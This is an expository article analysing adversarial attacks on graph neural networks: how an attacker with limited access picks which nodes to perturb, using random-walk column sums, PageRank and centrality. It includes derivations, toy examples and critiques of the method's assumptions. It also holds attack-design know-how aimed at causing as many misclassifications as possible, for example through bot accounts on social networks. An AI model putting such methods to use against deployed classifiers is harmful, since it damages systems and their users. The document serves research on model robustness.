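# Centrality and random-walk scores for choosing attack targets in graph neural networks, compared with PageRank

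## Graph neural networks and attacks with limited node access

A graph neural network (GNN) is a machine-learning model that takes a graph as input. The graph consists of nodes, edges that connect some of them, and a list of numbers for each node, called its features. GNNs are used in recommender systems, social network analysis and drug discovery. A common task is node classification, in which the model assigns each node to one of a few classes.

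Citation graphs are the usual test data. Kipf and Welling (2016), in *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks*, introduced the graph convolutional network (GCN), still one of the most widely used GNNs, and tested it on collections of documents. Each document is a node, and each citation is an edge, which they treated as running both ways. A node's features are a bag of words, which records which words from a fixed vocabulary occur in the document. Training used the words and links of every document but the correct class of only 20 documents per class, and the model then classified other documents. The links help because a document often shares its class with the documents it cites.

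Three of these graphs, Cora, Citeseer and Pubmed, recur throughout the work on attacks. *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks* (Ngo, Alom and colleagues, 2026) uses all three to re-evaluate seven well-known attacks. The figures below come from *Towards More Practical Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks* (Ma, Ding and Mei, 2020), except for the last column, which follows from the node and edge counts. Kipf and Welling give slightly higher edge counts for the same graphs.

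| Graph | Nodes | Edges | Classes | Features per node | Mean number of neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 2,708 | 5,278 | 7 | 1,433 | 3.9 |
| Citeseer | 3,327 | 4,552 | 6 | 3,703 | 2.7 |
| Pubmed | 19,717 | 44,324 | 3 | 500 | 4.5 |

Nodes vary a good deal around the means. *Representation Learning on Graphs with Jumping Knowledge Networks* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2018) points out that most nodes in a citation graph have few edges, while a few hubs have many.

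### What a layer computes

A GCN is a stack of layers, and each layer replaces every node's list of numbers with a new one. It averages the lists of the node and its neighbours, multiplies the average by a matrix of weights, and applies a nonlinear function to the result. The function is usually ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. For node j:

new h_j = ReLU( W × (1/d_j) × sum of h_i over j and its neighbours )

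Here h_i is node i's current list, and W holds the weights, which the model learns in training and applies to every node. The degree d_j is the number of j's neighbours, counting j itself because each node has a self-loop, an edge to itself. Without the self-loop, a node's average would not include its own features.

Suppose four documents are linked in a chain, 1–2–3–4, and each has a single feature, the number of times the word "protein" occurs. The counts are 3, 0, 6 and 1. Document 2 has degree 3, counting a link to itself, and its average is (3 + 0 + 6)/3 = 3. With a weight of 0.5, the layer's output for document 2 is 1.5. With a weight of −0.5, the product is −1.5, which ReLU changes to 0.

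Kipf and Welling's own layer weights neighbour i by 1/√(d_i d_j) instead of 1/d_j, so a well-connected neighbour gets less weight. For a node of degree 3, a neighbour of degree 12 has weight 1/6, compared with 1/3 under the plain average. The theory of attacks mostly uses the plain average because it leads directly to random walks.

With L layers, a node's output depends only on the features of nodes up to L edges away. After one layer, the numbers at document 1 depend on documents 1 and 2. The second layer averages in document 2's new numbers, which already depend partly on document 3. Kipf and Welling mostly used two layers. Deeper GCNs do worse on citation graphs, and this is one reason Xu and colleagues designed the jumping knowledge network (JK-Net). It combines the results of all its layers at the end. The attack experiments commonly use a JK-Net with seven layers.

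The last layer gives each node one number per class, called a logit, and the prediction is the class with the largest logit. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities that sum to 1.

### The transition matrix

The averaging weights fit into a single matrix M with one row and one column per node. Entry (j, i) equals 1/d_j if i is a neighbour of j or is j itself, and 0 otherwise. In the chain of four documents, the row for document 2 is

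(1/3, 1/3, 1/3, 0).

M is also the transition matrix of a random walk. A walker at document 2 moves to document 1, stays, or moves to document 3, each with probability 1/3. Every row sums to 1, but M need not be symmetric. The walker goes from 2 to 1 with probability 1/3 but from 1 to 2 with probability 1/2, because it has only two options at document 1.

Multiplying M by itself gives the probabilities for two steps. The row for document 1 in M² is (5/12, 5/12, 1/6, 0). The last entry is zero because document 4 is three edges away, which is too far to reach in two steps or two layers. Under a simplifying assumption about ReLU, Xu and colleagues proved that the L-step probabilities from a given node match, in expectation, the relative influence of each node's features on that node's output.

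### Loss and misclassification rate

An attack's damage can be measured by the misclassification rate or the classification loss, and the two can disagree. The misclassification rate is the share of nodes that the model assigns to the wrong class. The classification loss is a continuous measure of how wrong the outputs are. Kipf and Welling used the cross-entropy, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the right class, summed over the labelled nodes. For their analysis, Ma and colleagues used a related loss from work on image classifiers, the Carlini–Wagner loss. It is the largest logit minus the logit of the right class, so it is zero for every correct prediction and positive for every wrong one.

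Suppose there are three nodes and two classes, and compare two attacks.

| | Probability of the right class at the three nodes | Cross-entropy | Carlini–Wagner loss | Misclassification rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 | 0.84 | 0 | 0 |
| Attack A | 0.9, 0.8, 0.02 | 4.24 | 3.89 | 1/3 |
| Attack B | 0.9, 0.45, 0.45 | 1.70 | 0.40 | 2/3 |

Attack A produces two and a half times the cross-entropy of attack B but half as many errors. Its whole effect is on one node, whose prediction became wrong as soon as the probability of the correct class fell below 0.5. Both losses keep growing after that point. How easily a prediction flips depends on the node's classification margin, which Ngo and colleagues define as the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any wrong class. In the first row, the margins are 0.8, 0.6 and 0.2.

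### The two-step attack

Most earlier attacks on GNNs assumed an adversary who could inspect the model, or at least query it, and who could alter any node. Ma and colleagues removed these assumptions in their 2020 paper. The model has finished training and stays fixed. The attacker has the graph and perhaps a rough idea of what type of model is in use, but no parameters, no predictions and no training labels. The attack then has two steps:

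1. Select a set S of at most r nodes, none with a degree above the cap m.
2. Add the same vector ε, a small change to the features, to every node in S.

Both limits come from social networks, where an attacker typically controls a few bot accounts that are unlikely to be among the best-connected, and where taking over a celebrity's account is hard. The cap uses high degree as a rough proxy for celebrity. This rationale doesn't apply to citation graphs, but the cap still rules out the obvious choice of altering the hubs.

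In the experiments, r was 1% of the nodes, or about 27 in Cora, 33 in Citeseer and 197 in Pubmed. The cap m was the lowest degree among the best-connected 10%, 20% or 30% of nodes, depending on the run. The 30% setting is the strictest because it limits the attacker to the least connected nodes.

The second step needs some knowledge of which features matter. On a social platform, this might be common sense about demographic fields. Ma, Deng and Mei (2021), in *Adversarial Attack on Graph Neural Networks as An Influence Maximization Problem*, note that a real attacker could tailor ε to each account, and treat a single shared ε as the worst case for the attacker. The individual features in the benchmark graphs have no known meaning, so Ma and colleagues had to simulate this knowledge in the 2020 experiments. They computed how the loss responds to each feature, averaged over all nodes, and took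 the 2% of features with the strongest response (28 of the 1,433 in Cora). They then shifted each of these features by a fixed amount λ in the direction that raises the loss.

The responses came from the model under attack, and in 2021 Ma and colleagues conceded that the earlier set-up was "not completely black-box". They instead built their own ε from 20 separately trained GCNs. The leak matters less for comparing selection rules than for judging the absolute damage, because every rule in the 2020 experiments used a vector built the same way, regardless of which nodes it selected.

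The other problem is the size of the changes. The experiments used the Deep Graph Library's copies of the three graphs, and the library's documentation describes its Cora features as row-normalized, which usually means that each document's entries sum to 1. If the tests used the features in that form, adding or subtracting 1 at 28 of them, as the main experiments did with λ = 1, far outweighs the document's original content. *A Separation Principle for Adversarial Attacks and Defense of Graph Neural Networks* (Mafi, Jafarpour and Pirani, 2026) sets stricter limits. On Cora and Citeseer, where a word is either present or absent, the attacker may only switch entries between 0 and 1. On Pubmed, whose features are continuous, the paper limits the total size of the change instead.

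### Perturbed nodes, affected nodes and other kinds of attack

A perturbed node is one whose features the attacker alters. An affected node is one whose prediction may change as a result, even if the attacker did not alter it directly. If the attacker alters document 1 in the chain and the model has two layers, the predictions for documents 1, 2 and 3 may change, but document 4 is safe. *GAIM* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2024) bases its attack on this distinction. It keeps the node budget and the degree cap, and scores a candidate by how many of its neighbours within the model's reach would change class under some permitted alteration of the candidate's features. Yang and colleagues use "target node" for a node the attacker alters, while Ngo and colleagues use it for a node the attacker hopes to see misclassified.

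The attack of Ma, Ding and Mei is an evasion attack, which means that the model trains on clean data and then classifies altered data at test time. In a poisoning attack, by contrast, the adversary alters the graph before training, so the model's weights change as well. Ma, Ding and Mei's attack is also untargeted, meaning that an error on any node counts as a success.

Changing features leaves M unchanged, so an attacker can compute a score before the attack and rely on the same matrix during it. Adding or deleting an edge, by contrast, changes the degrees and therefore the entries of M.

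Other attacks called "black-box" are often much less restricted. *Target-Aware Interaction-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Black-Box Node Injection Attacks* (2026) describes an attacker who can query the model a limited number of times and adds one fabricated node to the graph to flip the prediction for one chosen victim. Ma and colleagues observe that the meaning of "black-box" varies widely, and that computer-vision researchers sometimes call the setting without queries "no-box".

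### Which nodes to alter

In 2021 Ma and colleagues defined the attacker's aim as maximizing the number of misclassified nodes, whereas the 2020 formulation used the loss. The attacker cannot evaluate either quantity. Even with access to the predictions, trial and error would be infeasible, because the 10% cap leaves roughly 2,400 of Cora's nodes available and there are more than 10^60 ways to choose 27 of them.

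If one ignores the nonlinear function, as Mafi and colleagues do, a change ΔX in the features shifts the logits by Â^L ΔX W, where Â is the matrix of Kipf and Welling's neighbour weights and W is here the product of the weights of all layers. The factor Â^L depends only on the graph, and W depends only on the trained model. Mafi and colleagues use both factors, and when their attacker controls only some of the nodes, they take that subset as given. In the setting of Ma, Ding and Mei, the attacker knows Â^L but not W, and must choose the subset.

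The practical approach is to compute a score for each node from the graph, discard the nodes above the cap, and alter the r highest-scoring nodes that remain. Possible scores include the column sums of M^L, PageRank (a score from a random walk that keeps restarting), and older centrality measures such as degree. The question is which score, without information from the model, picks the nodes that cause the most errors.

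## Why random walks approximate a node's effect on the loss

Degree, betweenness and PageRank come from the general study of networks, whereas the column sums of M^L come from an analysis of the GCN itself. This analysis began in 2018, when Xu and colleagues related the effect of one node's features on another node's output to a random walk. In 2020 Ma and colleagues extended this result to the loss and obtained a score for each node.

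### From one node's features to another node's output

An attacker who alters node i needs to know how much the output at node j will change. For a small alteration, the attacker can estimate this from the derivative ∂H_j/∂X_i, where H_j is the vector of logits at node j and X_i is the vector of features at node i. The derivative is a matrix with one row per class and one column per feature, and each entry is the rate at which one logit changes with one feature.

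Take the chain of four documents, 1–2–3–4, and a two-layer GCN that keeps a single number per node. Document 2's word count can reach the output for document 1 in two ways:

- Document 1 averages in the count in the first layer and averages in its own new number in the second. The averaging weights are 1/2 and 1/2, and their product is 1/4.
- Document 2 averages in its own count in the first layer, with weight 1/3, and document 1 averages in document 2's new number in the second, with weight 1/2. The product is 1/6.

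If we ignore ReLU, the derivative is (1/4 + 1/6) = 5/12 times the product of the two layers' weights. The probability that a two-step random walk from document 1 ends at document 2 is also 5/12. These match because the chain rule and the formula for the walk's probability both multiply the averaging weights along each path and add up the products.

ReLU complicates this because its derivative is 1 for a positive input and 0 for a negative one, so a path contributes only if every ReLU along it has a positive input. If the first-layer ReLU at document 2 has a negative input, document 2's influence on document 1 drops from 5/12 to 1/4, and document 3's drops from 1/6 to zero because its only path to document 1 runs through document 2.

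Xu and colleagues dealt with the switches by treating them as random. They assumed that every path is active with the same probability ρ. Each path's expected contribution is then ρ times what it would be without ReLU, and the expected derivative is

E[∂H_j/∂X_i] = ρ × (W_L ⋯ W_1) × [M^L]_ji

where W_1 to W_L are the weight matrices of the L layers. Only the last factor depends on which two nodes are involved, and anyone with the graph can compute it.

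Their theorem concerns a slightly different quantity, the influence distribution of node j, which is the sum of the absolute values of the entries of ∂H_j/∂X_i for each i, divided by the total over all i. The theorem equates this, in expectation, with the distribution of an L-step walk from j. The attack needs only the formula above. The theorem is less exact than that formula because the average of a ratio usually differs from the ratio of the averages, and absolute values cause a similar problem.

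### Equal activation of paths

Xu and colleagues adapted the assumption about paths from theoretical work on ordinary neural networks. In *Open Problem*, Choromanska, LeCun and Ben Arous (2015) described their own assumptions as "possibly unrealistic" and asked whether the theory could do without some of them. Kawaguchi (2016), in *Deep Learning without Poor Local Minima*, dropped most of them but kept weaker versions of two: that all paths are equally likely to be active, and that a path's activation is independent of the inputs and the weights. He noted that the original independence assumption is unrealistic because it makes a path's activation unrelated to the data. Xu and colleagues state only that paths are equally likely to be active, but their proof moves the weights outside the expectation, which also requires activations to be independent of the weights.

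Ma and colleagues (2021) made this explicit by replacing each ReLU with a random switch that passes its input through unchanged with probability γ and otherwise returns zero. In a trained model, the fixed weights and features fully determine whether a real ReLU is on or off. The random switch can also let negative numbers through. In the earlier example of document 2 with a weight of −0.5, ReLU always turns −1.5 into 0, while the switch returns −1.5 with probability γ.

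The assumption does hold in one setting. *Spurious Local Minima of Deep ReLU Neural Networks* (2018) proves both of Kawaguchi's conditions for networks with a special choice of starting weights. But the proof covers the network before training, and the attacker targets a trained model.

One NeurIPS reviewer of the 2020 paper by Ma and colleagues objected that this assumption in particular might limit how well the theory applies in the real world. Ma and colleagues agreed that it seemed rather strong, but replied that it approximately holds "at a coarse level". They thought this was enough to design an attack, and said their experiments seemed to support that view.

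This reply has some merit. The models in the experiments had 32 numbers per node in each hidden layer, so the derivative sums over many paths, and a column sum then adds up the effects on many nodes. Random differences between paths should partly cancel. Systematic differences would not, for example if ReLUs were active more often in one region of the graph than in another. A successful attack is also weak evidence for the assumption, because an attack can work for other reasons.

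Xu and colleagues offered more direct evidence. They trained GCNs with two, four and six layers on Cora and, for individual nodes, drew heat maps of the influence distribution beside heat maps of the random walk. The maps look similar, but this is a comparison by eye of a few nodes, with no numerical measure of agreement. The maps also use one colour for all probabilities above 0.2 and leave out nodes with probabilities below 0.001.

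The heat maps also don't test whether ρ is the same for every node being influenced, which matters more for the attack. An influence distribution compares the influence of different nodes on one node j, and it always sums to 1. A column sum adds up the influence of one node i on many different nodes, so ρ must be the same for all of them. Suppose that paths into document 1 are active with probability 0.6 and paths into document 2 with probability 0.2. Each document's heat map would still match its random walk, but the same random-walk probability would correspond to three times as much influence on document 1 as on document 2, and the column sum would count both equally.

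Without equal activation, one can still prove an upper bound. Much of this work is about over-squashing, the loss of information when a GNN compresses messages from many distant nodes into a list of fixed length. *How does over-squashing affect the power of GNNs?* (2023) bounds the size of the derivative by a constant times an entry in a power of a matrix built from the graph. For a GCN with plain averaging, the same reasoning gives

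size of ∂H_j/∂X_i ≤ (product of the sizes of W_1, …, W_L) × [M^L]_ji

because the derivative of ReLU never exceeds 1. *Understanding Oversquashing in GNNs through the Lens of Effective Resistance* (2023) and *Adaptive Graph Rewiring to Mitigate Over-Squashing in Mesh-Based GNNs for Fluid Dynamics* (2025) use bounds of this type. A bound is enough to show that distant nodes have little influence, but it cannot rank nodes. A node with a ceiling of 0.4 may have an actual influence of 0.05, while one with a ceiling of 0.2 has 0.15.

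Getting an equality requires either assuming equal activation again, as *Topological Neural Networks* (2024) does, or removing the nonlinear function, as *Over-Squashing in GNNs and Causal Inference of Rewiring Strategies* (2025) does. In a linear GNN, the weights cancel, so the relative influence of two nodes on a third is exactly the ratio of two entries in a matrix power.

### From the outputs to the loss

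Suppose the attacker adds the vector ε to the features of node i. To first order, the total loss changes by

Δ_i = sum over all nodes j of a_j · (∂H_j/∂X_i) ε

where a_j is the gradient of node j's loss with respect to its logits. Ma and colleagues used the Carlini–Wagner loss, which makes a_j very simple. If the model classifies j correctly, the loss is zero and stays zero under a small change, so a_j consists of zeros. If the model gets j wrong, the loss is the predicted class's logit minus the right class's, so a_j has a 1 for the predicted class, a −1 for the right class, and zeros elsewhere.

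The attacker doesn't know which nodes the model gets wrong. Ma and colleagues therefore assumed that every node has the same chance q_k of belonging to class k, and that the model's chance p(k|l) of predicting class k for a node of class l is also the same everywhere. The expected value of a_j is then a list of numbers c that does not depend on j. Combining this with the expected derivative gives their Proposition 1:

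expected Δ_i = C × (sum of column i of M^L), with C = ρ c · (W_L ⋯ W_1 ε)

C contains everything the attacker cannot see, but it is the same for all nodes, so as long as it is positive, the attacker can rank the nodes without knowing its value. To first order, the predicted effect of altering a set of nodes is the sum of their separate effects, so the best set is the r nodes with the highest column sums among those the degree cap allows. Ma and colleagues named this rule the random-walk column sum, or RWCS. For the chain of four documents with two layers, the column sums are 0.81, 1.19, 1.19 and 0.81, so an attacker with no degree cap would alter one of the middle documents.

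The proof also relies on an unstated assumption that a_j and the derivative are uncorrelated, since it replaces the expectation of their product with the product of their expectations. This assumption is doubtful, because the ReLUs that determine the derivative at node j also help determine whether the model misclassifies j.

### The other premises

**Averaging weights.** Proposition 1 is about a GCN that weights every neighbour by 1/d_j. With Kipf and Welling's weights, 1/√(d_i d_j), the degrees along the interior of a path still appear in the same way and only the two ends differ. The influence of i on j becomes

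√(d_j/d_i) × [M^L]_ji

Xu and colleagues regarded the difference as small, especially when the two degrees are close. It can be larger, as with the neighbour of degree 12 in the earlier example, whose influence is halved. In the chain, the column sums change from 0.81 and 1.19 to 0.89 and 1.09, which narrows the gap but preserves the order. The degree cap also helps, because it removes the candidates with the largest d_i. Xu and colleagues used Kipf and Welling's weights in their trained models, and gave this as the reason some high-degree nodes had different colours in the two sets of heat maps.

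**Labels and errors distributed alike.** The label assumption concerns each node separately, so linked documents can still share a class. But it requires the model to make the same kinds of error at the same rate throughout the graph, and Xu and colleagues give reason to doubt this. They show that in some parts of a citation graph, typically where the surroundings look like a tree, two-layer GCNs tend to fail and three- or four-layer ones succeed. In other parts, the reverse is true.

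The direction of the errors can also vary. Suppose the attacker's ε pushes predictions towards class B. A class A document that cites mostly class B documents may already be misclassified as B, and the push raises its loss. In a community of mostly class A documents, the typical error may instead be a class B document misclassified as A, whose loss the push lowers. Two nodes with equal column sums can therefore have effects of opposite sign, depending on their community.

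Another NeurIPS reviewer of Ma and colleagues' paper pointed out that an attacker could do more damage with more carefully designed perturbations. But C is the same for every node only because all nodes share one ε. If each node had its own ε, each column sum would have its own multiplier, which would depend on the hidden weights. Even a uniform rule can produce unequal changes. Under the limits that Mafi and colleagues set for Cora and Citeseer, for example, adding a word has no effect on a document that already contains it.

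**A small perturbation.** ReLU and the Carlini–Wagner loss are both piecewise linear, meaning that their plots consist of straight segments. For a GCN built from them, the first-order formula is therefore exact until some ReLU switches on or off or some node's predicted class changes. Beyond that point, its accuracy has to be tested by experiment. In the 2020 experiments, the loss rose almost in proportion to the perturbation strength λ, which Ma and colleagues took as evidence that the approximation works. However, we would also expect a straight line from a strong perturbation, for a different reason explained below.

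### What the constant C depends on

Ma and colleagues treat C as an unknown constant and leave the expected gradient c in the form in which it arises in their proof. The simplification that follows is not part of their paper, but it uses only their definitions. For class k, they have

c_k = −q_k (1 − p(k|k)) + sum over l ≠ k of p(k|l) q_l

The first term comes from nodes of class k that the model gets wrong, and the second from nodes of other classes that the model assigns to k. Multiplying out the first term gives −q_k + p(k|k) q_k, and the second part of this is just what is missing from the sum:

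c_k = (sum over all l of p(k|l) q_l) − q_k

c_k = predicted frequency of class k − true frequency of class k

So C depends on whether the model predicts some classes too often, not just on how many errors it makes. Suppose 1,000 nodes are split evenly between classes A and B. If the model puts 100 A nodes in B and 100 B nodes in A, it makes 200 errors but still predicts each class 500 times. Both entries of c are then zero, so C is zero, and under Proposition 1 the expected change in the loss is zero whichever node the attacker alters, regardless of the node's column sum.

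Now suppose the model classifies 150 A nodes as B and 50 B nodes as A. It still makes 200 errors, but it predicts A 400 times and B 600 times, so c = (−0.1, 0.1). Pushing the logits towards B raises the expected loss. Pushing them towards A lowers it, because C is then negative, and the nodes with the highest column sums become the worst ones to alter.

In the experiments, ε follows the average gradient of the loss, which largely determines the sign of C. Each row of M^L sums to 1, so under the assumptions of Proposition 1 the expected average gradient is exactly ρ times c multiplied by W_L ⋯ W_1. Moving along this gradient makes C positive unless c is zero, but it does not guarantee that C is large. An attacker who relies on common sense about the features would have to find the right direction some other way.

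Using the cross-entropy instead gives a similar result. Its gradient for class k is the predicted probability of k, minus 1 if k is the right class. The average of this gradient over nodes is the mean predicted probability of k minus the true frequency of k. Training tends to remove this difference. If the last layer adds a learned constant to each class's logit, and training reaches a minimum with no penalty on those constants, the difference is zero on the training nodes. It may be nonzero on other nodes, but there is no reason to expect it to be large.

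Under the Carlini–Wagner loss, correctly classified nodes contribute nothing to the first-order change. Before the attack, the two-layer GCN correctly classified about 85.6% of test nodes in Cora, 75.1% in Citeseer and 85.7% in Pubmed. The whole predicted effect therefore comes from nodes the model already misclassifies, roughly one in seven in Cora and Pubmed and one in four in Citeseer, while the attacker wants to cause errors among the rest.

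### Strong perturbations

Column sums have a better justification when the perturbation is large. In their 2021 paper, Ma and colleagues used the equal-activation assumption to show that the expected logits at node j after the attack are

H_j(after) = H_j(before) + R_j × s

R_j is the total influence that node j receives from the perturbed nodes, that is, the sum of [M^L]_ji over every i in S. The list s = ρ W_L ⋯ W_1 ε has one number per class and is the same for all nodes. Call the class with the largest entry in s the favoured class. As the perturbation grows, any node that receives some influence eventually gets the favoured class as its prediction. If that is the wrong class for j, its Carlini–Wagner loss is from then on

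(a constant) + R_j × (s for the favoured class − s for j's true class)

This loss increases linearly with R_j. Summing it over the nodes gives a weighted sum of the entries [M^L]_ji, where each weight depends only on the true class of j. If the other classes are spread evenly around each candidate node, this sum is roughly proportional to the column sum.

The table shows three nodes, one each from classes A, B and C. For each unit of strength, the attack adds 2 to the class A logit, adds 0.5 to the class B logit and subtracts 1 from the class C logit, so A is the favoured class. For simplicity, all three nodes receive the same influence.

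| True class | Logits for A, B, C before the attack | Loss at strength 0 | Strength 1 | Strength 2 | Strength 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 2, 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 1, 3, 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| C | 0, 1, 2 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 10 |
| Total | | 1 | 1 | 5 | 14 |

Before the attack, the model misclassifies only the A node, which it assigns to B. A weak perturbation towards A therefore reduces the total loss, at a rate of 1.5 per unit of strength. The formula for c gives the same answer. The model predicts A too rarely and B too often, so c = (−1/3, 1/3, 0), and multiplying by the shifts gives −0.5 per node, or −1.5 for three nodes. The total loss reaches zero at strength 2/3 and then climbs. From strength 2 onwards, it rises by 4.5 per unit, with 1.5 from the B node and 3 from the C node. An attacker relying on a first-order calculation at strength 0 would reject this attack, even though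 it produces a loss of 14 at strength 4.

A sufficiently strong perturbation also makes the equal-activation assumption unnecessary. Suppose the attacker adds ε = λu to every perturbed node, where u is a fixed vector and λ is a very large positive number. Because ReLU(λx) = λ ReLU(x) for any positive λ, the first layer's output at each node the perturbation has reached is close to λ × ReLU(W_1 u), multiplied by the share of perturbed nodes in that node's average. All affected nodes thus hold approximately the same list, scaled up or down, and the same ReLUs are active wherever the perturbation dominates. The next layer averages these scaled copies and applies the same weights and ReLU to all of them, so its outputs are also approximately scaled copies of one list. After L layers, the logits at node j are λ × R_j × (a list common to all nodes), plus an error that stays bounded as λ grows.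 The argument requires ε to be the same at every perturbed node and the common list to have a single largest entry.

The experiments may well have come close to this regime for many nodes. If each document's features sum to 1, as the library's description of its Cora data suggests, averaging leaves that total unchanged. The attack alters 28 features, so when λ = 1, the features of a document that receives 1% of its influence from perturbed nodes shift by a total of 0.28. In 2021 Ma and colleagues used λ = 10, which makes the shift 2.8, nearly three times the original total.

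The argument does not apply to nodes whose true class is the one the perturbation favours. The perturbation pushes these nodes towards the correct class, so their loss goes to zero, as it does for the A node in the table. If all classes were the same size, this would exclude a seventh of the nodes in Cora and a third of those in Pubmed. The column sum still counts influence on these nodes in full. A node surrounded by documents of the favoured class can therefore have a high score even though perturbing it does no damage or even corrects some errors. An attacker without labels or predictions cannot identify such nodes from the graph.

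The column sum of M^L also overcounts nodes that receive too little influence for the perturbation to overcome their margin. If such a node is correctly classified, its Carlini–Wagner loss stays at zero, but its small entry in M^L still adds to the sum. A candidate that influences hundreds of nodes slightly may therefore score as high as one that influences a few strongly, even though only the second raises the loss at a given perturbation strength.

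## What the random-walk column sum rewards

The random-walk column sum of node i, for walks of L steps, is the sum of column i of M^L:

RWCS_L(i) = sum over all nodes j of [M^L]_ji

The score approximates node i's total influence on all outputs, including its own. A node scores high when it has many neighbours that have few neighbours of their own.

The example graph has 27 nodes in three separate pieces. Two are stars, each with a centre c and four leaves. The third is a tree of 17 nodes, with a root h, four children n, and three leaves under each child. Counting self-loops, c, h and n all have degree 5 and every leaf has degree 2. Any difference between the scores of c, h and n must therefore come from their surroundings.

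### Rows and columns

For one of the stars, M² is:

| From ↓ to → | Centre | Leaf 1 | Leaf 2 | Leaf 3 | Leaf 4 | Row sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centre | 0.44 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 1 |
| Leaf 1 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 1 |
| Leaf 2 | 0.35 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 1 |
| Leaf 3 | 0.35 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.10 | 1 |
| Leaf 4 | 0.35 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 1 |
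| Column sum | 1.84 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 5 |

Every row sums to 1 because a walk has to end somewhere, so row sums cannot rank the nodes. In the model, row j gives each reachable node's share of the influence on node j's output. Column i lists node i's share of the influence on every output, and these shares can add up to more or less than 1. The average column sum is exactly 1, because the whole matrix sums to the number of nodes.

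If a walk starts at a node chosen uniformly at random, the probability that it ends at node i after L steps is RWCS_L(i) divided by the number of nodes. In the example graph, such a two-step walk ends at a given star centre with probability 1.84/27, or 6.8%, compared with an average of 3.7% per node.

### Reversing the walk

A column sum describes walks that end at i. It is easier to see what makes it large after converting it into a statement about walks that start at i. The conversion uses the identity

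d_j [M^L]_ji = d_i [M^L]_ij

For one step, both sides equal 1 if i and j are neighbours or the same node, and 0 otherwise. For a longer walk, the probability of any path from j to i is the product of 1/d over every node on the path except the last. The reversed path has the same factors for the nodes in between, but has 1/d_i instead of 1/d_j for its starting node. Multiplying the first probability by d_j and the second by d_i therefore gives the same number, and adding up all paths of length L proves the identity.

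This is the time-reversibility that Lovász (1993) describes for walks on undirected graphs in *Random Walks on Graphs*. His walker always moves to a neighbour, but adding self-loops, which let it stay in place, doesn't affect the argument. Directed edges would affect it, because the walker could not retrace its path. The identity therefore depends on treating citations as undirected edges, as Kipf and Welling did.

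The star's matrix gives a quick check. The entry from a leaf to the centre is 0.35, and the entry from the centre to a leaf is 0.14. Multiplying each entry by the degree of its starting node gives 2 × 0.35 and 5 × 0.14, which both equal 0.7.

Substituting the identity into the definition gives

RWCS_L(i) = d_i × (sum over j of [M^L]_ij / d_j)

RWCS_L(i) = d_i × (expected value of 1/degree at the end of an L-step walk from i)

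The first factor is larger for nodes with many neighbours, and the second is larger for nodes near others that have few. The second factor arises because each layer averages over a node and its neighbours. If a document has only one neighbour, that neighbour gets half the weight in the average, whereas each of 49 neighbours would get 2%.

If every node in the graph has the same degree, the two factors cancel and every node scores 1, whatever L is, so the score cannot distinguish between them. A node with no neighbours also scores 1, because its self-loop gives it degree 1 and the walk never leaves it. It therefore ranks above all the leaves in the example graph, although altering it can change only its own prediction.

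### Scores for different walk lengths

For L = 1, the score is just the sum of 1/d over the node and its neighbours:

- c: 1/5 + 4 × 1/2 = 2.20
- n: 1/5 + 1/5 + 3 × 1/2 = 1.90, where the second term comes from h
- h: 1/5 + 4 × 1/5 = 1.00

The root h has as many neighbours as c, but each of h's neighbours averages over five nodes, so h's score is no higher than the graph's average.

For L = 2, the score depends on the degrees of the nodes where two-step walks end. A walk from c ends at a leaf with probability 0.56 and otherwise at c, so the expected value of 1/degree is 0.56 × 1/2 + 0.44 × 1/5 = 0.368. Multiplying by 5 gives 1.84. The probability of ending at a leaf is 0.48 from h and 0.42 from n, which gives scores of 1.72 and 1.63. The root h now scores higher than its children because a two-step walk can reach the 12 leaves beneath them.

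| Node | Number in graph | Degree | L = 1 | L = 2 | L = 3 | L = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| c | 2 | 5 | 2.20 | 1.84 | 1.95 | 1.92 |
| h | 1 | 5 | 1.00 | 1.72 | 1.65 | 1.74 |
| n | 4 | 5 | 1.90 | 1.63 | 1.77 | 1.72 |
| Leaf of a star | 8 | 2 | 0.70 | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| Leaf of the tree | 12 | 2 | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.69 | 0.70 |

The column sums of c and h for L = 2 are close, although c has a strong influence on five nodes and h has a weak influence on 17. The entries for c are 0.44 on itself and 0.35 on each of its four leaves. The entries for h are 0.20 on itself, 0.08 on each of its four children and 0.10 on each of the 12 leaves.

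The attacker has to choose L without knowing how many layers the model has. In 2020, Ma and colleagues used L = 4 in their greedy variant of the score for every model, including two-layer GCNs and seven-layer JK-Nets. They reported that the attack is not sensitive to this choice. Their published evidence is for the greedy variant, where changing L between 3 and 7 typically moved the model's accuracy by less than two percentage points. A 2021 paper by Ma and colleagues also used L = 4 for the plain column sum.

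The example graph suggests why the plain score might be similarly stable. Adding a second step raises the score of h by 72%, but adding a fourth raises it by less than 6%. The order of h and n still flips at each step, since a walk from h cannot reach a leaf in fewer than two steps, but by L = 4 their scores differ by only 0.02. An attacker who chooses the wrong L would mostly swap nodes with nearly equal scores, unless the right value is 1. On a larger graph, where a walk takes longer to spread, the scores could take more steps to settle.

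### The one-step score as average coverage

The column sum for L = 1 also appears in research on network centrality, where it measures a node's contribution to groups of nodes. In *Efficient Computation of the Shapley Value for Game-Theoretic Network Centrality* (2014), Michalak, Aadithya and colleagues studied a measure that Suri and Narahari had proposed in 2008. The value of a group is the number of nodes that are in it or next to it. A node's score is the average amount it adds to this value when it joins, taken over all orders in which the nodes can be added to an empty group. This average is the node's Shapley value, a concept from the theory of how to divide a joint payoff among the members of a coalition.

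Node i gets credit for covering a neighbour u only if i joins before u and all of u's other neighbours. Counting i and u, this group has d_u nodes, each equally likely to come first, so the probability is 1/d_u. *Fast Algorithms for Game-Theoretic Centrality Measures* (2015) proves this step by counting the orderings. The same reasoning applies to i's coverage of itself. Adding up these probabilities gives the sum of 1/d over i and its neighbours, which is the column sum RWCS_1(i).

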